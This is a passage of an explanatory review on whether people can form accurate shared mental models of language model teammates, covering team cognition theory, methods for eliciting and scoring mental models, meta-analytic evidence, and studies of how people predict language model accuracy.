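# Can people form accurate shared mental models of language model teammates?

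## What it means to share a mental model of a language model

A mental model is a person's simplified internal picture of a system, used to explain what it does and predict what it will do next. Team members have a shared mental model when their pictures of the task and of one another are similar, or at least compatible enough for each to anticipate the others. Psychologists studying the training of military and aviation crews developed this idea in the early 1990s, and other researchers have since applied it to teams that include robots and AI systems. The newest of these systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text and increasingly complete whole tasks from written instructions.

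Suppose three analysts work at a firm that insures exporters against customers who do not pay. Ruth gathers a customer's accounts and writes up its history, Halim works out its cash flow, and Piet decides how much cover to offer. They work with an agent, a language model that can open files, search and run calculations over many steps without new instructions for each one. The agent extracts figures from annual reports and drafts the assessment. It does this well when a report follows the usual layout, but it often makes mistakes when the company has restated last year's figures in a footnote. How well the team can use the agent depends a good deal on whether all three analysts know this.

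### The picture in one person's head

The idea of a mental model is older than the research on teams. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that a thinking organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on the model before it acts. An engineer can work out in thought that a bridge will bear a train, which is cheaper than building bridges by trial and error. Craik noted that a model need not look like its object. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like a tide, but it gave the right water level because it combined oscillations the way the sea does. Craik also expected any such model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

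By that standard, Ruth needs a mental model that lets her correctly predict whether the agent will catch a restated figure, but she doesn't need a theory of neural networks.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed the modern theory of mental models in the early 1980s, and Donald Norman applied the idea to people using machines. In a 1983 passage quoted in the lecture slides *Mental Models*, Norman wrote that people form internal models of themselves and of the things they interact with. He thought these models were messy. One of his examples, which appears in the review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), is a person who presses "clear" on a calculator many more times than necessary, a habit that works even though the mental model behind it is wrong. According to the same review, mental models are stored in long-term memory and change slowly, and people have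 trouble correcting wrong ones.

### From one person to a team

In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that a team performs better when its members' mental models align, because members can then predict what their teammates will need and do. They listed as many as four models for each person, covering the task, the equipment, the teammates and the way the team interacts. Later writers usually reduce these to two: a taskwork model of the job, including its procedures, its equipment and what can go wrong, and a teamwork model of the people, their roles and habits, and who tells whom what. The distinction has empirical support from *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), in which 56 pairs of undergraduates flew simulated combat missions and the researchers could tell the two kinds of model apart in the data.

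A language model agent fits awkwardly into this scheme. It is software, so Halim's knowledge that it misreads restated figures looks like knowledge of equipment. But the agent also does part of the work and hands it back, and his expectation that it will flag a missing page rather than fill the gap with a plausible number is closer to knowledge of a colleague.

Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas explain in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness* how a shared model helps a team. Common knowledge gives each member accurate expectations of the others, so the team can coordinate without much explicit planning. This matters most when there is no time to talk. Halim knows that Piet cannot set a limit without the currency of the debt, so he tells Piet the currency without being asked.

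The evidence that teams with shared mental models need to talk less is weaker than one might expect. Stout and her co-authors describe a flight-simulation experiment by Volpe and colleagues in which pairs who knew each other's roles coordinated and performed better. Those pairs volunteered information more often than the other pairs, but did not differ significantly in how often they communicated overall. According to *Exploring The Role Of Shared Mental Models For Implicit Coordination In Teams*, earlier researchers had mostly measured how similar team members' mental models were, and to some degree how accurate, without examining whether they led to unspoken coordination.

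The theory also doesn't require everyone to know the same things. Stout and colleagues give the example of a fighter pilot who works with a radar officer. The pilot doesn't need to understand the radar in detail, but does need to know when the scope lacks a crucial piece of flight information, so as to supply it. They conclude that teammates need compatible knowledge, and that overlap is not important in itself.

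### Two meanings of "shared"

When a team includes a language model, "shared" can mean that the people agree on what to expect from the model. For example, if Ruth, Halim and Piet were each shown the same report, they would predict the same result from the agent. "Shared" can also mean that a person and the model, such as Ruth and the agent, work from compatible understandings of what the assessment is for, who does which part and what counts as finished.

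*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* uses "shared" to describe the understanding between a person and a machine. In the simplest case, a team has one human and one artificial member, whose mental models converge until each makes equivalent predictions about the task and about the other. The review criticizes some robotics research for saying a single robot had a "shared" mental model without comparing the robot's knowledge with a human partner's. It also found that, as of 2022, no version of the human-AI concept had been quantitatively linked to better team performance.

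The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an experiment that illustrates what goes wrong when this understanding is missing. Three-member crews controlled a remotely piloted aircraft, and one member was a synthetic teammate, a program that could exchange messages in restricted English. It communicated well enough but did not anticipate what information the humans needed, so they had to ask for it, which delayed their work on targets. The humans then adopted the program's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

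Either kind of sharing can exist without the other. The three analysts could agree completely about an agent that represents nothing about them, and use that agreement to divide the work sensibly. Or Ruth, after months of refining her instructions, could have a routine that works well with the agent but that her colleagues know nothing about. Evidence that a person and a model work well together is therefore not evidence that the people on a team agree about the model.

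### Agreeing, being right, and some neighbouring ideas

Similarity is how closely people's mental models agree with one another, and accuracy is how closely a mental model agrees with the facts, in this case what the language model does. The psychologist Nancy Cooke noted that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong."

Suppose Ruth and Halim each predict whether the agent will handle each of ten reports correctly. They give the same answer for nine of them, so their similarity is 90%. When the agent works through the reports, Ruth proves right about five and Halim about four, so neither predicted better than a coin flip would, even though they mostly agreed.

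Two people who are both highly accurate must also agree most of the time. On a yes-or-no question they disagree only if one of them is wrong, so if Ruth and Halim were each right about nine reports in ten, they could differ on at most two in ten. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because they could both make the same mistakes.

Some researchers leave accuracy out of the definition of a shared mental model because it involves no comparison between teammates. That is reasonable for conventions, such as which side of the corridor people walk on or how the analysts name their files, where all that matters is that everyone does the same thing. But whether the agent misreads a footnote doesn't depend on what the team agrees on.

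Four other terms are easy to confuse with these. The table gives a test case for each, using the insurance team.

| Term | Meaning | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | How closely people's mental models agree with one another | Do Ruth and Halim, in separate rooms, predict the same result for the next report? |
| Accuracy | How closely a mental model agrees with what the language model does | Does the agent then do what Ruth predicted? |
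| Trust | Willingness to depend on the agent when something is at stake | Would Piet let the agent's figure set the limit on a large account? |
| Situation awareness | A grasp of what is going on at the moment | Does Halim know that the agent has last year's accounts open this morning? |
| Common ground | What people know and also take one another to know | Can Ruth leave the restated figures unmentioned because she knows that Piet knows? |
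| Transactive memory | Knowing who knows what | When a point of bankruptcy law comes up, does Ruth know whom to ask? |

Situation awareness is the concept researchers most often confuse with mental models, since people use both to predict. A mental model lasts, while situation awareness belongs to a particular moment. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light over the Florida Everglades and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. As airline pilots, they knew what an autopilot does, but they had lost track of its state at that moment.

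Common ground requires more than similar mental models, because each person must also be aware of what the others know. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* treats common ground as the basis on which people predict one another. It also describes a "basic compact", an often tacit agreement to keep coordination from failing. It is an open question whether a language model can take part in an agreement like this.

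Transactive memory depends on team members knowing different things and knowing whom to ask, rather than on having similar mental models. If Halim has studied the agent's mistakes and the others know to ask him, the team may do well even if its three members have quite different mental models of the agent.

### Knowing when to accept an answer

For people who take advice from an AI system, the most useful part of a mental model is knowing where the system makes mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the division between inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Someone who knows that the agent gets restated accounts wrong can accept its figures for ordinary reports and override them for restated ones.

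Reliance means acting on a model's output. People over-rely when they act on a wrong output, as Halim does when he pastes a misread figure into his cash-flow sheet, and under-rely when they reject a correct one. People use their mental models to decide when to rely on an AI system, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) describes, but other factors also affect the decision. For example, Piet may use a figure he does not trust because his deadline is in an hour.

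Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Say Ruth looks at fifty of the agent's extractions and puts her confidence in each at 80%. If forty are correct, she is perfectly calibrated. But because her ratings are all the same, they don't help Piet decide which ten to check. For that, she would need discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. Both measures also apply to the confidence the agent attaches to its own answers.

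### What is odd about this colleague

Bansal and colleagues found that people's mental models of an AI system depend on how simple its error boundary is, how random that boundary is, and how many features of the task people have to keep in mind. Language models seem unfavourable on all three counts. The agent that extracts figures on Monday may summarise a court ruling on Tuesday and repair a spreadsheet formula on Wednesday, and what Ruth learned about it from the figures may not help her much with the ruling. Its answers can also vary between runs, so it may extract the right debt total from a report once and a wrong one from the same report an hour later. Such a report doesn't fall on a fixed side of the error boundary, because the agent has only some probability of getting it right.

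A human junior who is out of his depth usually shows it, with a vague paragraph or a question at the wrong moment. The agent's mistaken assessments can be as well written as its sound ones, so Piet can't rely on a cue he has used for his whole career.

A language model can also change more abruptly than a human colleague usually does, because a vendor may replace one version with another within months. The analysts' mental models change slowly, so by then they may describe a system that is no longer in use.

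### Teammate or tool

People disagree about whether "teammate" is the right word for a language model. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces this disagreement to two pioneers of interactive computing in the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider's vision led towards computers as partners, while Douglas Engelbart wanted systems that extend a person's intellect and stay under that person's control.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known current defender of the view that AI should be treated as a tool. He doubts that designers can build the perfect teammate that users would expect from the word "teammate", and expects users to be misled and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it clear who is in charge. In terms of mental models, his objection is that the word "teammate" leads people to apply the wrong model, that of a human colleague.

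The National Academies committee considered this objection but kept the word. It defines a team as members who hold different roles, depend on one another and work towards a common goal. A search dog fits this definition, unlike a soldier's helmet or map, though nobody supposes that the dog thinks like its handler or shares the handler's authority. The committee argued that the word lets designers draw on decades of research into how team members back one another up, and that more capable technology needs more coordination. It granted that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates. It also wanted humans in charge and warned against giving AI systems human-like features, so it disagrees with Shneiderman less than the difference in terms suggests. The remaining dispute is whether people can use the word without forming a false picture of the system.

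Researchers use the word "teammate" loosely. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) cites an evaluation by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teaming, which found that nearly half of the AI-teammate literature concerned an assistant, with one person working with one system and always initiating the interaction. Describing an agent as a teammate may not mean finding it useful, either. In *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of students working with AI agents, students who had a "supportive" agent rated it less helpful than other students rated a "cognitive" one, yet used more teammate and peer vocabulary when they wrote about the collaboration. This is at most weak evidence, because the difference in vocabulary was about one standard deviation with a confidence interval from almost zero to more than two, and word counts are not a validated measure of how people regard an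 agent.

Whether the agent is called a tool or a teammate matters less for the study of mental models than one might expect from how heated the debate is. If the agent is only a tool, Ruth, Halim and Piet still need an accurate picture of it, and they still gain from knowing what the others expect of it. The only difference is that the agent doesn't need a compatible picture of them.

Four questions about the analysts remain, whichever word one prefers. Accuracy is whether they can predict what the agent will get right. Agreement is whether their predictions match one another's. Durability is whether those predictions still hold after the vendor replaces the version they learned on. Reliance is whether an analyst who knows about the restated footnotes will check them when the draft is on the screen and Piet is waiting.

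## How team researchers elicit and score mental models

To answer any of these questions about Ruth, a researcher first has to get her mental model into a form that other people can examine, which team researchers call elicitation. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* recounts Donald Norman's point that there is always a gap between a user's mental model and the researcher's model of it. Norman distinguished both from the system itself and from the engineer's model of the system. At the insurance firm, the system is the agent and the engineer's model is the vendor's documentation. The user's mental model is what Ruth believes about the agent, and the researcher's model is what a visiting psychologist writes down about those beliefs, which is all the psychologist can analyse.

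Those notes can omit knowledge Ruth uses or include knowledge she doesn't. She may check restated figures out of habit and not think to mention it, or she may repeat a warning she heard in training but ignores when she works.

### Asking people and watching them

The simplest method is an interview. In an unstructured interview, the psychologist follows up on whatever seems interesting, such as the last time the agent got a figure badly wrong. In a structured one, she asks all three analysts the same questions in the same order, which makes their answers easier to compare but loses some detail. Both methods rely on Ruth to observe and report her own reasoning, which people do unreliably. Questionnaires have the same weakness and also limit Ruth to the answers offered.

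In a think-aloud session, Ruth talks through her reasoning while she works on a report. This relies less on her memory than an interview does, but it misses whatever she does too quickly to put into words, and talking may change how she works. In teach-back, a related method, she explains the agent to someone else, as she might to a new colleague.

Asking someone about their mental model can also change it. If the psychologist asks whether the agent copes with restated figures, Ruth learns that restated figures may be a problem. The first interview might therefore improve the mental model that a second interview measures a week later.

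In process tracing, researchers record what people click on, what information they open, how long they take and sometimes where they look, instead of asking them questions. Walsh and Feigh (2023), in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, used such records from a map-based decision task to sort participants into "heuristic" decision-makers, who take shortcuts, and "analytic" ones. Their classifier misclassified 7.8% of cases when the task was set in Chicago and 19.1% when it was set in Houston. But the researchers inferred the two groups themselves, so these error rates don't show whether the participants really thought in those two ways. The same behaviour can also have different causes. If Piet accepts a figure without opening the source document, he may trust the agent or just be tired.

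### Ratings, maps and cards

Team researchers most often use conceptual methods, in which team members judge how concepts relate. The researcher first lists concepts that matter for the task, usually with help from experts. For relatedness ratings, each person then scores every pair of concepts, typically from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related), so a list of eight concepts requires 28 ratings.

A program called Pathfinder can turn these ratings into a network, with shorter links between more closely related concepts. In its most common setting, it removes the direct link between two concepts if another route connects them through links that are all shorter. Suppose Ruth gives "footnote" and "restated figure" a 7, "restated figure" and "check by hand" a 6, and "footnote" and "check by hand" a 3. Pathfinder removes the third link because the two shorter ones already connect that pair, leaving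 a chain from "footnote" through "restated figure" to "check by hand".

Researchers who use relatedness ratings assume that a mental model is a web of associations, but the ratings don't record how the concepts are related. Suppose Ruth thinks restated figures make the agent less accurate, while Halim thinks the agent takes special care with them. Both would rate "restated figures" and "accuracy" as highly related, and the psychologist would count this as agreement. Causal mapping fixes this problem by having participants rate the effect of each concept on the other, for example from −3 (greatly decreases it) to +3 (greatly increases it). This is more tedious, because each pair needs two ratings.

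In concept mapping, people arrange concepts, often in the order that the steps of a task happen. This suits procedures, but it forces a sequence onto things that people do at the same time. In card sorting, people sort cards labeled with the concepts into piles of related cards. Two people's mental models count as similar if they group the same cards, though their reasons may differ.

The list of concepts limits all of these methods. If the psychologist leaves footnotes off the list, the three analysts could get a perfect similarity score while disagreeing about the agent's most important weakness. She could instead let them describe the agent in their own words and code the answers afterwards, but each analyst may bring up different concepts, which makes the answers hard to compare.

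In a prediction test, the psychologist shows Ruth a report, asks her what the agent will do with it, and then runs the agent. The test doesn't measure how her knowledge is organized. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* reports that most authors think researchers should measure mental models by the expectations they produce, because those expectations are what help a team. The method assumes that the test cases resemble Ruth's real work. It also misses her reasons, so a rule of thumb that happens to work scores as well as a sound one until the cases change. This approach is most developed in studies of language models. Some, for example, estimate the human generalization function, which describes how people who see a model answer one question revise their expectations of how it will answer another.

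Nearly all researchers in this area question team members one at a time and combine the results. Nancy Cooke has argued for questioning the team together, for instance by having the three analysts draw one map, because the map would then reflect the personalities and leadership habits that shape their work. Few researchers have tried this. In some experiments on shared mental models, researchers don't elicit the models. In one, they treated having shared displays as having a shared model of the task.

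### Scoring similarity

Researchers usually score relatedness ratings by correlating two people's grids. The correlation is 1 when their ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when one person's ratings fall exactly as the other's rise. The "QAP correlation" that many papers report is an ordinary correlation, named after a procedure for testing significance when the entries in a grid are not independent of one another.

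Researchers score networks and maps by counting shared links. Suppose Halim's network connects "footnote" to both "restated figure" and "check by hand", with no link between the other two. Of the three links that appear in either his network or Ruth's, they share one. To calculate Pathfinder's own index, C, researchers find the share of each concept's neighbours that the two networks have in common, then average those shares. Here the shares are a half, a half and zero, so C is one third.

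Researchers usually compare causal maps with a distance ratio, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two people's ratings divided by the largest possible sum. The ratio runs from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps that are as different as possible.

*Evaluating shared mental model measures* gives good reason not to treat these scores as interchangeable, although researchers often have. In its experiment, 96 pairs of psychology students learned a combat flight simulator. Before their scored mission together, each student completed a concept map, relatedness ratings and a causal map, using the same eight concepts, such as "find the enemy" and "protect your teammate". If the three methods measured the same thing, pairs who scored as similar on one should have scored as similar on the others.

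The three measures mostly did not agree. The strongest correlation, between relatedness ratings and causal maps, was −0.26, so they shared about 7% of their variance. The minus sign is expected because a low distance ratio means high similarity. Concept maps were not significantly related to either measure. When the researchers paired every student with every other student except their real partner, creating 18,240 artificial pairs, the correlations were even weaker.

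The researchers also checked whether the scoring formulas caused the disagreement between scores, by applying both the correlation and the distance ratio to each kind of rating. Scores from different formulas agreed much better when they used the same ratings than scores from the same formula did when they used different ratings. The kind of judgement people were asked to make therefore affected the scores more than the formula did. For example, two students can agree about the order of the steps in a mission without agreeing about which steps affect which. However, the students had little time to learn the game or get to know each other, and similarity scores might converge more in teams that have worked together for years.

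### Scoring accuracy

Researchers score accuracy with much the same arithmetic, but they compare each person's ratings with an answer key instead of another person's ratings. The key may be an expert's ratings or an ideal model of the system itself. The ideal model is preferable in principle but often hard to obtain. A team's accuracy is usually the average of its members' scores.

Average scores can underrate teams whose members specialize, so Cooke proposed alternatives. One tests each person only on the knowledge needed for their own role, another tests them on their teammates' roles, and a third checks whether at least one member knows each important fact. In her studies, teams tended to learn more about one another's roles over time, and this correlated with better performance.

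This example shows how much the similarity of teammates' mental models can differ from their accuracy. Ann, Ben and Cho use the same language model for five kinds of task. The table gives the model's actual success rate on each kind of task and the rate each person believes it achieves.

| Kind of task | True rate | Ann | Ben | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
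| 3 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Ann and Ben differ only on the fourth task, by 0.2, so their mean absolute difference over the five tasks is 0.04. Ann and Cho differ by 0.18 on average, and Ben and Cho by 0.22. Ann and Ben agree most but are the least accurate, so a manager who saw only the similarity scores might mistakenly send Cho for retraining.

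The choice of formula also affects the scores. Because beliefs about success rates run from 0 to 1, the mean absolute difference is the same as the distance ratio, but correlation gives different results. Ben's answers don't vary, so his correlation with anyone else is undefined, and the only pair with a score is Ann and Cho, at 0.69. Ann's correlation with the true rates is 0.84, which looks excellent, although she expects the model to succeed on 70% of attempts at a task where it succeeds on 30%. The correlation reflects that she knows which task is hardest, but not that she is far too optimistic about it. To decide whether to check the model's work, she needs to know how often it succeeds at least as much as which tasks are hardest for it.

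### What the scores predict in human teams

In the best-known experiment, *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, pairs of students flew simulated combat missions. Each of the 112 students completed grids of paired comparisons alone, and the researchers used a network-based algorithm to measure how similar partners' answers were. Pairs with more similar models of the task, and of the team, worked together better on later missions and performed better. Team process fully mediated the link between similarity and performance, meaning that once the researchers accounted for how partners worked together, similarity had no detectable link to performance of its own. With only 56 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest direct link.

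Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, studied 71 military combat teams and found that similarity predicted performance for both task and team models. Accuracy was also related to performance, though some other studies found only a marginal effect.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), the largest early synthesis, combined 231 correlations from 65 studies covering 3,738 teams. After correction for unreliable measurement, team cognition and performance correlated at 0.38. "Team cognition" here includes transactive memory, so the more relevant figures are those for similarity, 0.30, and accuracy, 0.34. Their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the data don't show which matters more. The correlations were weaker when researchers measured performance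 objectively, at 0.25 for similarity and 0.30 for accuracy. People who rate a team's performance may be influenced by seeing that its members understand one another.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also found that cognition still predicted performance after they accounted for team process and cohesion. Adding cognition raised the share of variance explained from 11.6% to 18.4%. This fits poorly with full mediation, under which cognition would add nothing. The finding probably deserves more weight than the flight experiment because it covers far more teams.

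Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, updated this work with 128 studies and 4,943 teams. The overall correlation with performance was 0.35. It was 0.39 for similarity and accuracy combined and 0.29 for transactive memory, the reverse of the earlier order. The overall estimate counts 7,775 teams, more than the database contains, so some teams were apparently counted more than once and the estimate is probably less precise than it looks.

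*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), a separate meta-analysis, examined whether the link between similarity and performance depends on how researchers measure similarity. It covered 23 studies of 1,511 teams and excluded studies that measured only accuracy. The table gives the corrected correlations and the number of samples behind each.

| How researchers elicited the models | Link to team process | Link to performance |
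|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires or rating scales | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |
| Coding people's own descriptions | one sample only | 0.56 (2) |

The link between shared mental models and team performance is positive for every method, though its size varies. The link to team process appears only with methods that capture how knowledge is organized, not with questionnaires. The figure of 0.56 comes from only 47 teams, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine comparisons between methods with so few samples.

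Methods that barely correlate with one another can still all predict performance. If two measures each correlate 0.3 with performance and have nothing else in common, they correlate only 0.09 with each other. Each may capture a different part of what teammates share.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and influence probably runs in both directions, since teams that work well together also come to think alike. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a later meta-analysis, concluded that team cognition matters most when a team has few other supports for its performance, such as good leadership, structure or technology. Overall, shared mental models seem moderately associated with performance in human teams. These figures don't measure how much it helps for teammates to agree about a language model.

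### Using these methods with AI systems

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Some aimed to evaluate what users understand about a particular system, while others aimed to explore lay theories about a whole class of systems, such as what people think voice assistants are. Researchers also differ on what a mental model contains. Traditionally, they have studied people's beliefs about how a system behaves or how it works inside, but some look for analogies or for the human qualities that people see in an AI system.

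Most worryingly, the review finds that the type of system and the habits of a research community influence the choice of method more than any theory of mental models does. It offers nine practical guidelines for choosing methods more deliberately.

Sanchez is also the lead organizer of a workshop on this problem planned for 2027. Its proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, argues that interviews, think-aloud sessions, prediction tests and drawings rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes their results difficult to compare. The flight-simulator experiment suggests that this concern is justified, since its three methods disagreed even though the people, the task and the concepts were the same. Studies of AI systems usually differ from one another in all of these.

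The proposal also describes a mistake that a general questionnaire could easily miss. Programmers often keep a file called .gitignore, which lists files that their version-control software should leave out. A programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read those files may accidentally send sensitive data to an outside company. She could understand how language models work very well and still be wrong about this. To find the error, researchers would have to ask her a specific question about her agent and check her answer against what the agent does.

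Walsh and Feigh ran this kind of check on an AI system that gave advice in a map-based task. They asked untrained users how well the system had performed and compared the answers with its actual performance. On average, users judged it accurately, and most accurately when it had got everything right or everything wrong. When its performance was in between, they tended to rate it as "good" or "bad" instead of using the whole scale. Someone who did this with the five tasks above would make the largest errors on those with middling success rates.

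### When the answer key varies from run to run

Researchers can score a pilot's mental model of a cockpit against a manual or a senior pilot's answers. No document lists which annual reports a language model will misread, and an experienced user has only their own mental model, so scoring Ruth's answers against that user's would measure agreement rather than accuracy. To measure accuracy, researchers have to run the model on the reports and count how often it reads them correctly. Because the model's answers vary between runs, this count gives an estimated success rate.

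That estimate also has sampling error. If the true rate is *p* and the researcher makes *n* independent runs, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a task with a true rate of 0.6 and 20 runs, this is 0.11, so the researcher could easily measure 0.5 or 0.7. If she scored people against 20 runs of each of the five tasks, someone whose beliefs matched the true rates exactly would still appear to be wrong by about 0.07 on average, which is more than Cho's real error of 0.05. Twenty runs are therefore enough to show that Ben is badly wrong, but too few to tell a good mental model from a perfect one. With 500 runs per task, that person's apparent error would fall below 0.02.

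A success rate of 0.6 can also arise in two ways. The model might have a 60% chance of succeeding on every report, in which case experience would not raise Ruth's prediction accuracy above 60%. Or it might always succeed on 60% of reports and always fail on the rest, and then she could learn to recognize the reports it fails on and predict every outcome. Running each report once can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher who wants to know how much a person could learn to predict has to run the same reports repeatedly.

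Chance also makes it harder for prediction tests to show differences between people's mental models. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cho each predict success or failure on single attempts, with equal numbers of each kind of task. They always choose the outcome they think more likely. Ann and Ben predict success every time and are right on 69% of attempts. Cho, who has to guess on the third task, is right on about 75%. Someone who knew the true rates would be right on only 77%. Ann and Ben therefore get the same score, and their scores are much closer to Cho's than their mental models are.

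It is better to ask for a probability and score the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If a person states a probability *b*, the expected score is

(*b* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the person's own error, and the second is the model's randomness, which is the same for everyone and averages 0.160 over the five tasks. The expected scores are 0.218 for Ann, 0.258 for Ben and 0.164 for Cho, where lower is better. A researcher who has estimated the success rates from repeated runs can subtract the second term, which leaves errors of about 0.058 for Ann, 0.098 for Ben and 0.004 for Cho.

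The key also has to match how each person uses the agent. If Ruth writes clearer instructions than Halim, the agent may succeed on 90% of her attempts at a task and 60% of his. If each reports their own success rate, a similarity score will count the difference as disagreement, even though both are right.

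## How well people predict what a language model will do

People can't test a language model on every question they might ask it, so they generalize from what they have seen. Ruth sees the agent read one annual report correctly and expects it to read the next one correctly too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such expectations the human generalization function.

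### From one answer to the next

Suppose a person is thinking about a question x that they have not yet asked the model f. The probability they give to a correct answer is their prior belief, b(x | f). They then see how the model answers another question, x′. The probability they now give to a correct answer on x is their posterior belief, b(x | x′, f), and the change is

Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

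Suppose Ruth thinks the agent has a 70% chance of handling a shipping company's accounts correctly. If she then sees it misread a bank's accounts and lowers that estimate to 50%, Δ is −0.2.

Vafa and colleagues measured these beliefs in an online survey. They drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks that researchers use to test language models, ranging from school subjects and law to puzzles meant to be hard for a model. For each of 15 pairs of questions, respondents estimated the chance that a model would answer one correctly, saw a model's answer to the other, and revised their estimate. The survey did not name any model, so it measured what people expect of language models in general.

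In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs did not change people's estimates, probably because a correct answer about, say, a television sitcom is weak evidence that a model can do arithmetic. To avoid filling most of the survey with such pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and favoured those in later rounds. The resulting 18,972 judgements overstate how often people generalize, because the researchers favoured pairs likely to make them do so.

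When people revised their beliefs, they did so in predictable ways. BERT separated pairs that changed beliefs from pairs that did not with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule based only on whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted chances of 46% and 32%.

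People's generalizations about a model can be predictable but wrong. Llama-2, a 2023 model, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic sum wrong. It also kept track of football players who swapped positions, then failed an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second one right.

### Why a better model can do worse

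A benchmark fixes its questions in advance, so a model that is at least as good on every question never gets a lower score. In ordinary use, people choose the questions. Vafa and colleagues therefore define deployed performance as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

summed over all questions x. Here t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are x. That share depends on what the user believes about the model.

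Their example has two imaginary models. One answers all arithmetic questions correctly and no others. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question, but its user may well conclude that it can do all mathematics, while the user of the first model learns to keep to arithmetic.

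Say there are 100 questions of each kind. The first user asks only the arithmetic questions, so deployed performance is 1. The second user asks all 300, so deployed performance is 0.67. Vafa and colleagues prove that some choice of questions would produce a reversal like this for any two models where one is at least as good on every question, provided neither is always right or always wrong. The proof doesn't show that real users choose questions that way.

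Whether the second user is worse off depends on how much a mistake costs. She gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while the first user gets 100 right and none wrong. If a right answer saves a dollar and a wrong one costs fifty cents, the second model is worth $150 and the first $100. If a wrong answer costs two dollars, the second model is worth nothing.

To apply this to real models, Vafa and colleagues gave mistakes a weight, α. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model when its chance of being right is above α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers then scored people's estimated beliefs about eight models. If b is the believed chance that the model would be right, the belief earned b when the model was right and α(1 − b) when it was wrong. They divided the total by the highest possible total. The table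 shows the scores for four of the models at each threshold, and higher is better.

| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 has the best score of the eight models when mistakes do little harm and the worst when they do a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4 comes last only at the highest threshold, where it trails the much smaller Alpaca by 0.013. Also, no one in the study formed their beliefs by using GPT-4, because BERT estimated the beliefs from the survey about unnamed models.

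GPT-4's lead in the first column doesn't mean that people understand it better, either. Someone who gave every answer a 62% chance of being right, without reading the question, would score 0.57 on a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.46 on one that is right 35% of the time, which is about the spread in the table. The last column is more informative because, at a threshold of 99%, nearly all the weight falls on the answers a model got wrong. A score of 0.38 there means that people, by BERT's estimate, gave those wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right, and this was true of all eight models.

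### Rating a partner

Colleagues see much more of a model's work than survey respondents, who see one answer. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions in January 2023, alongside either another person or an AI system. The questions covered art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they and their partner had each got right. Two-thirds of the participants then learned both true scores.

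The AI partners were language models older than ChatGPT. The researchers picked models whose accuracy on each topic roughly matched the human partners' accuracy, so people who rated the AI higher were responding to something other than its performance.

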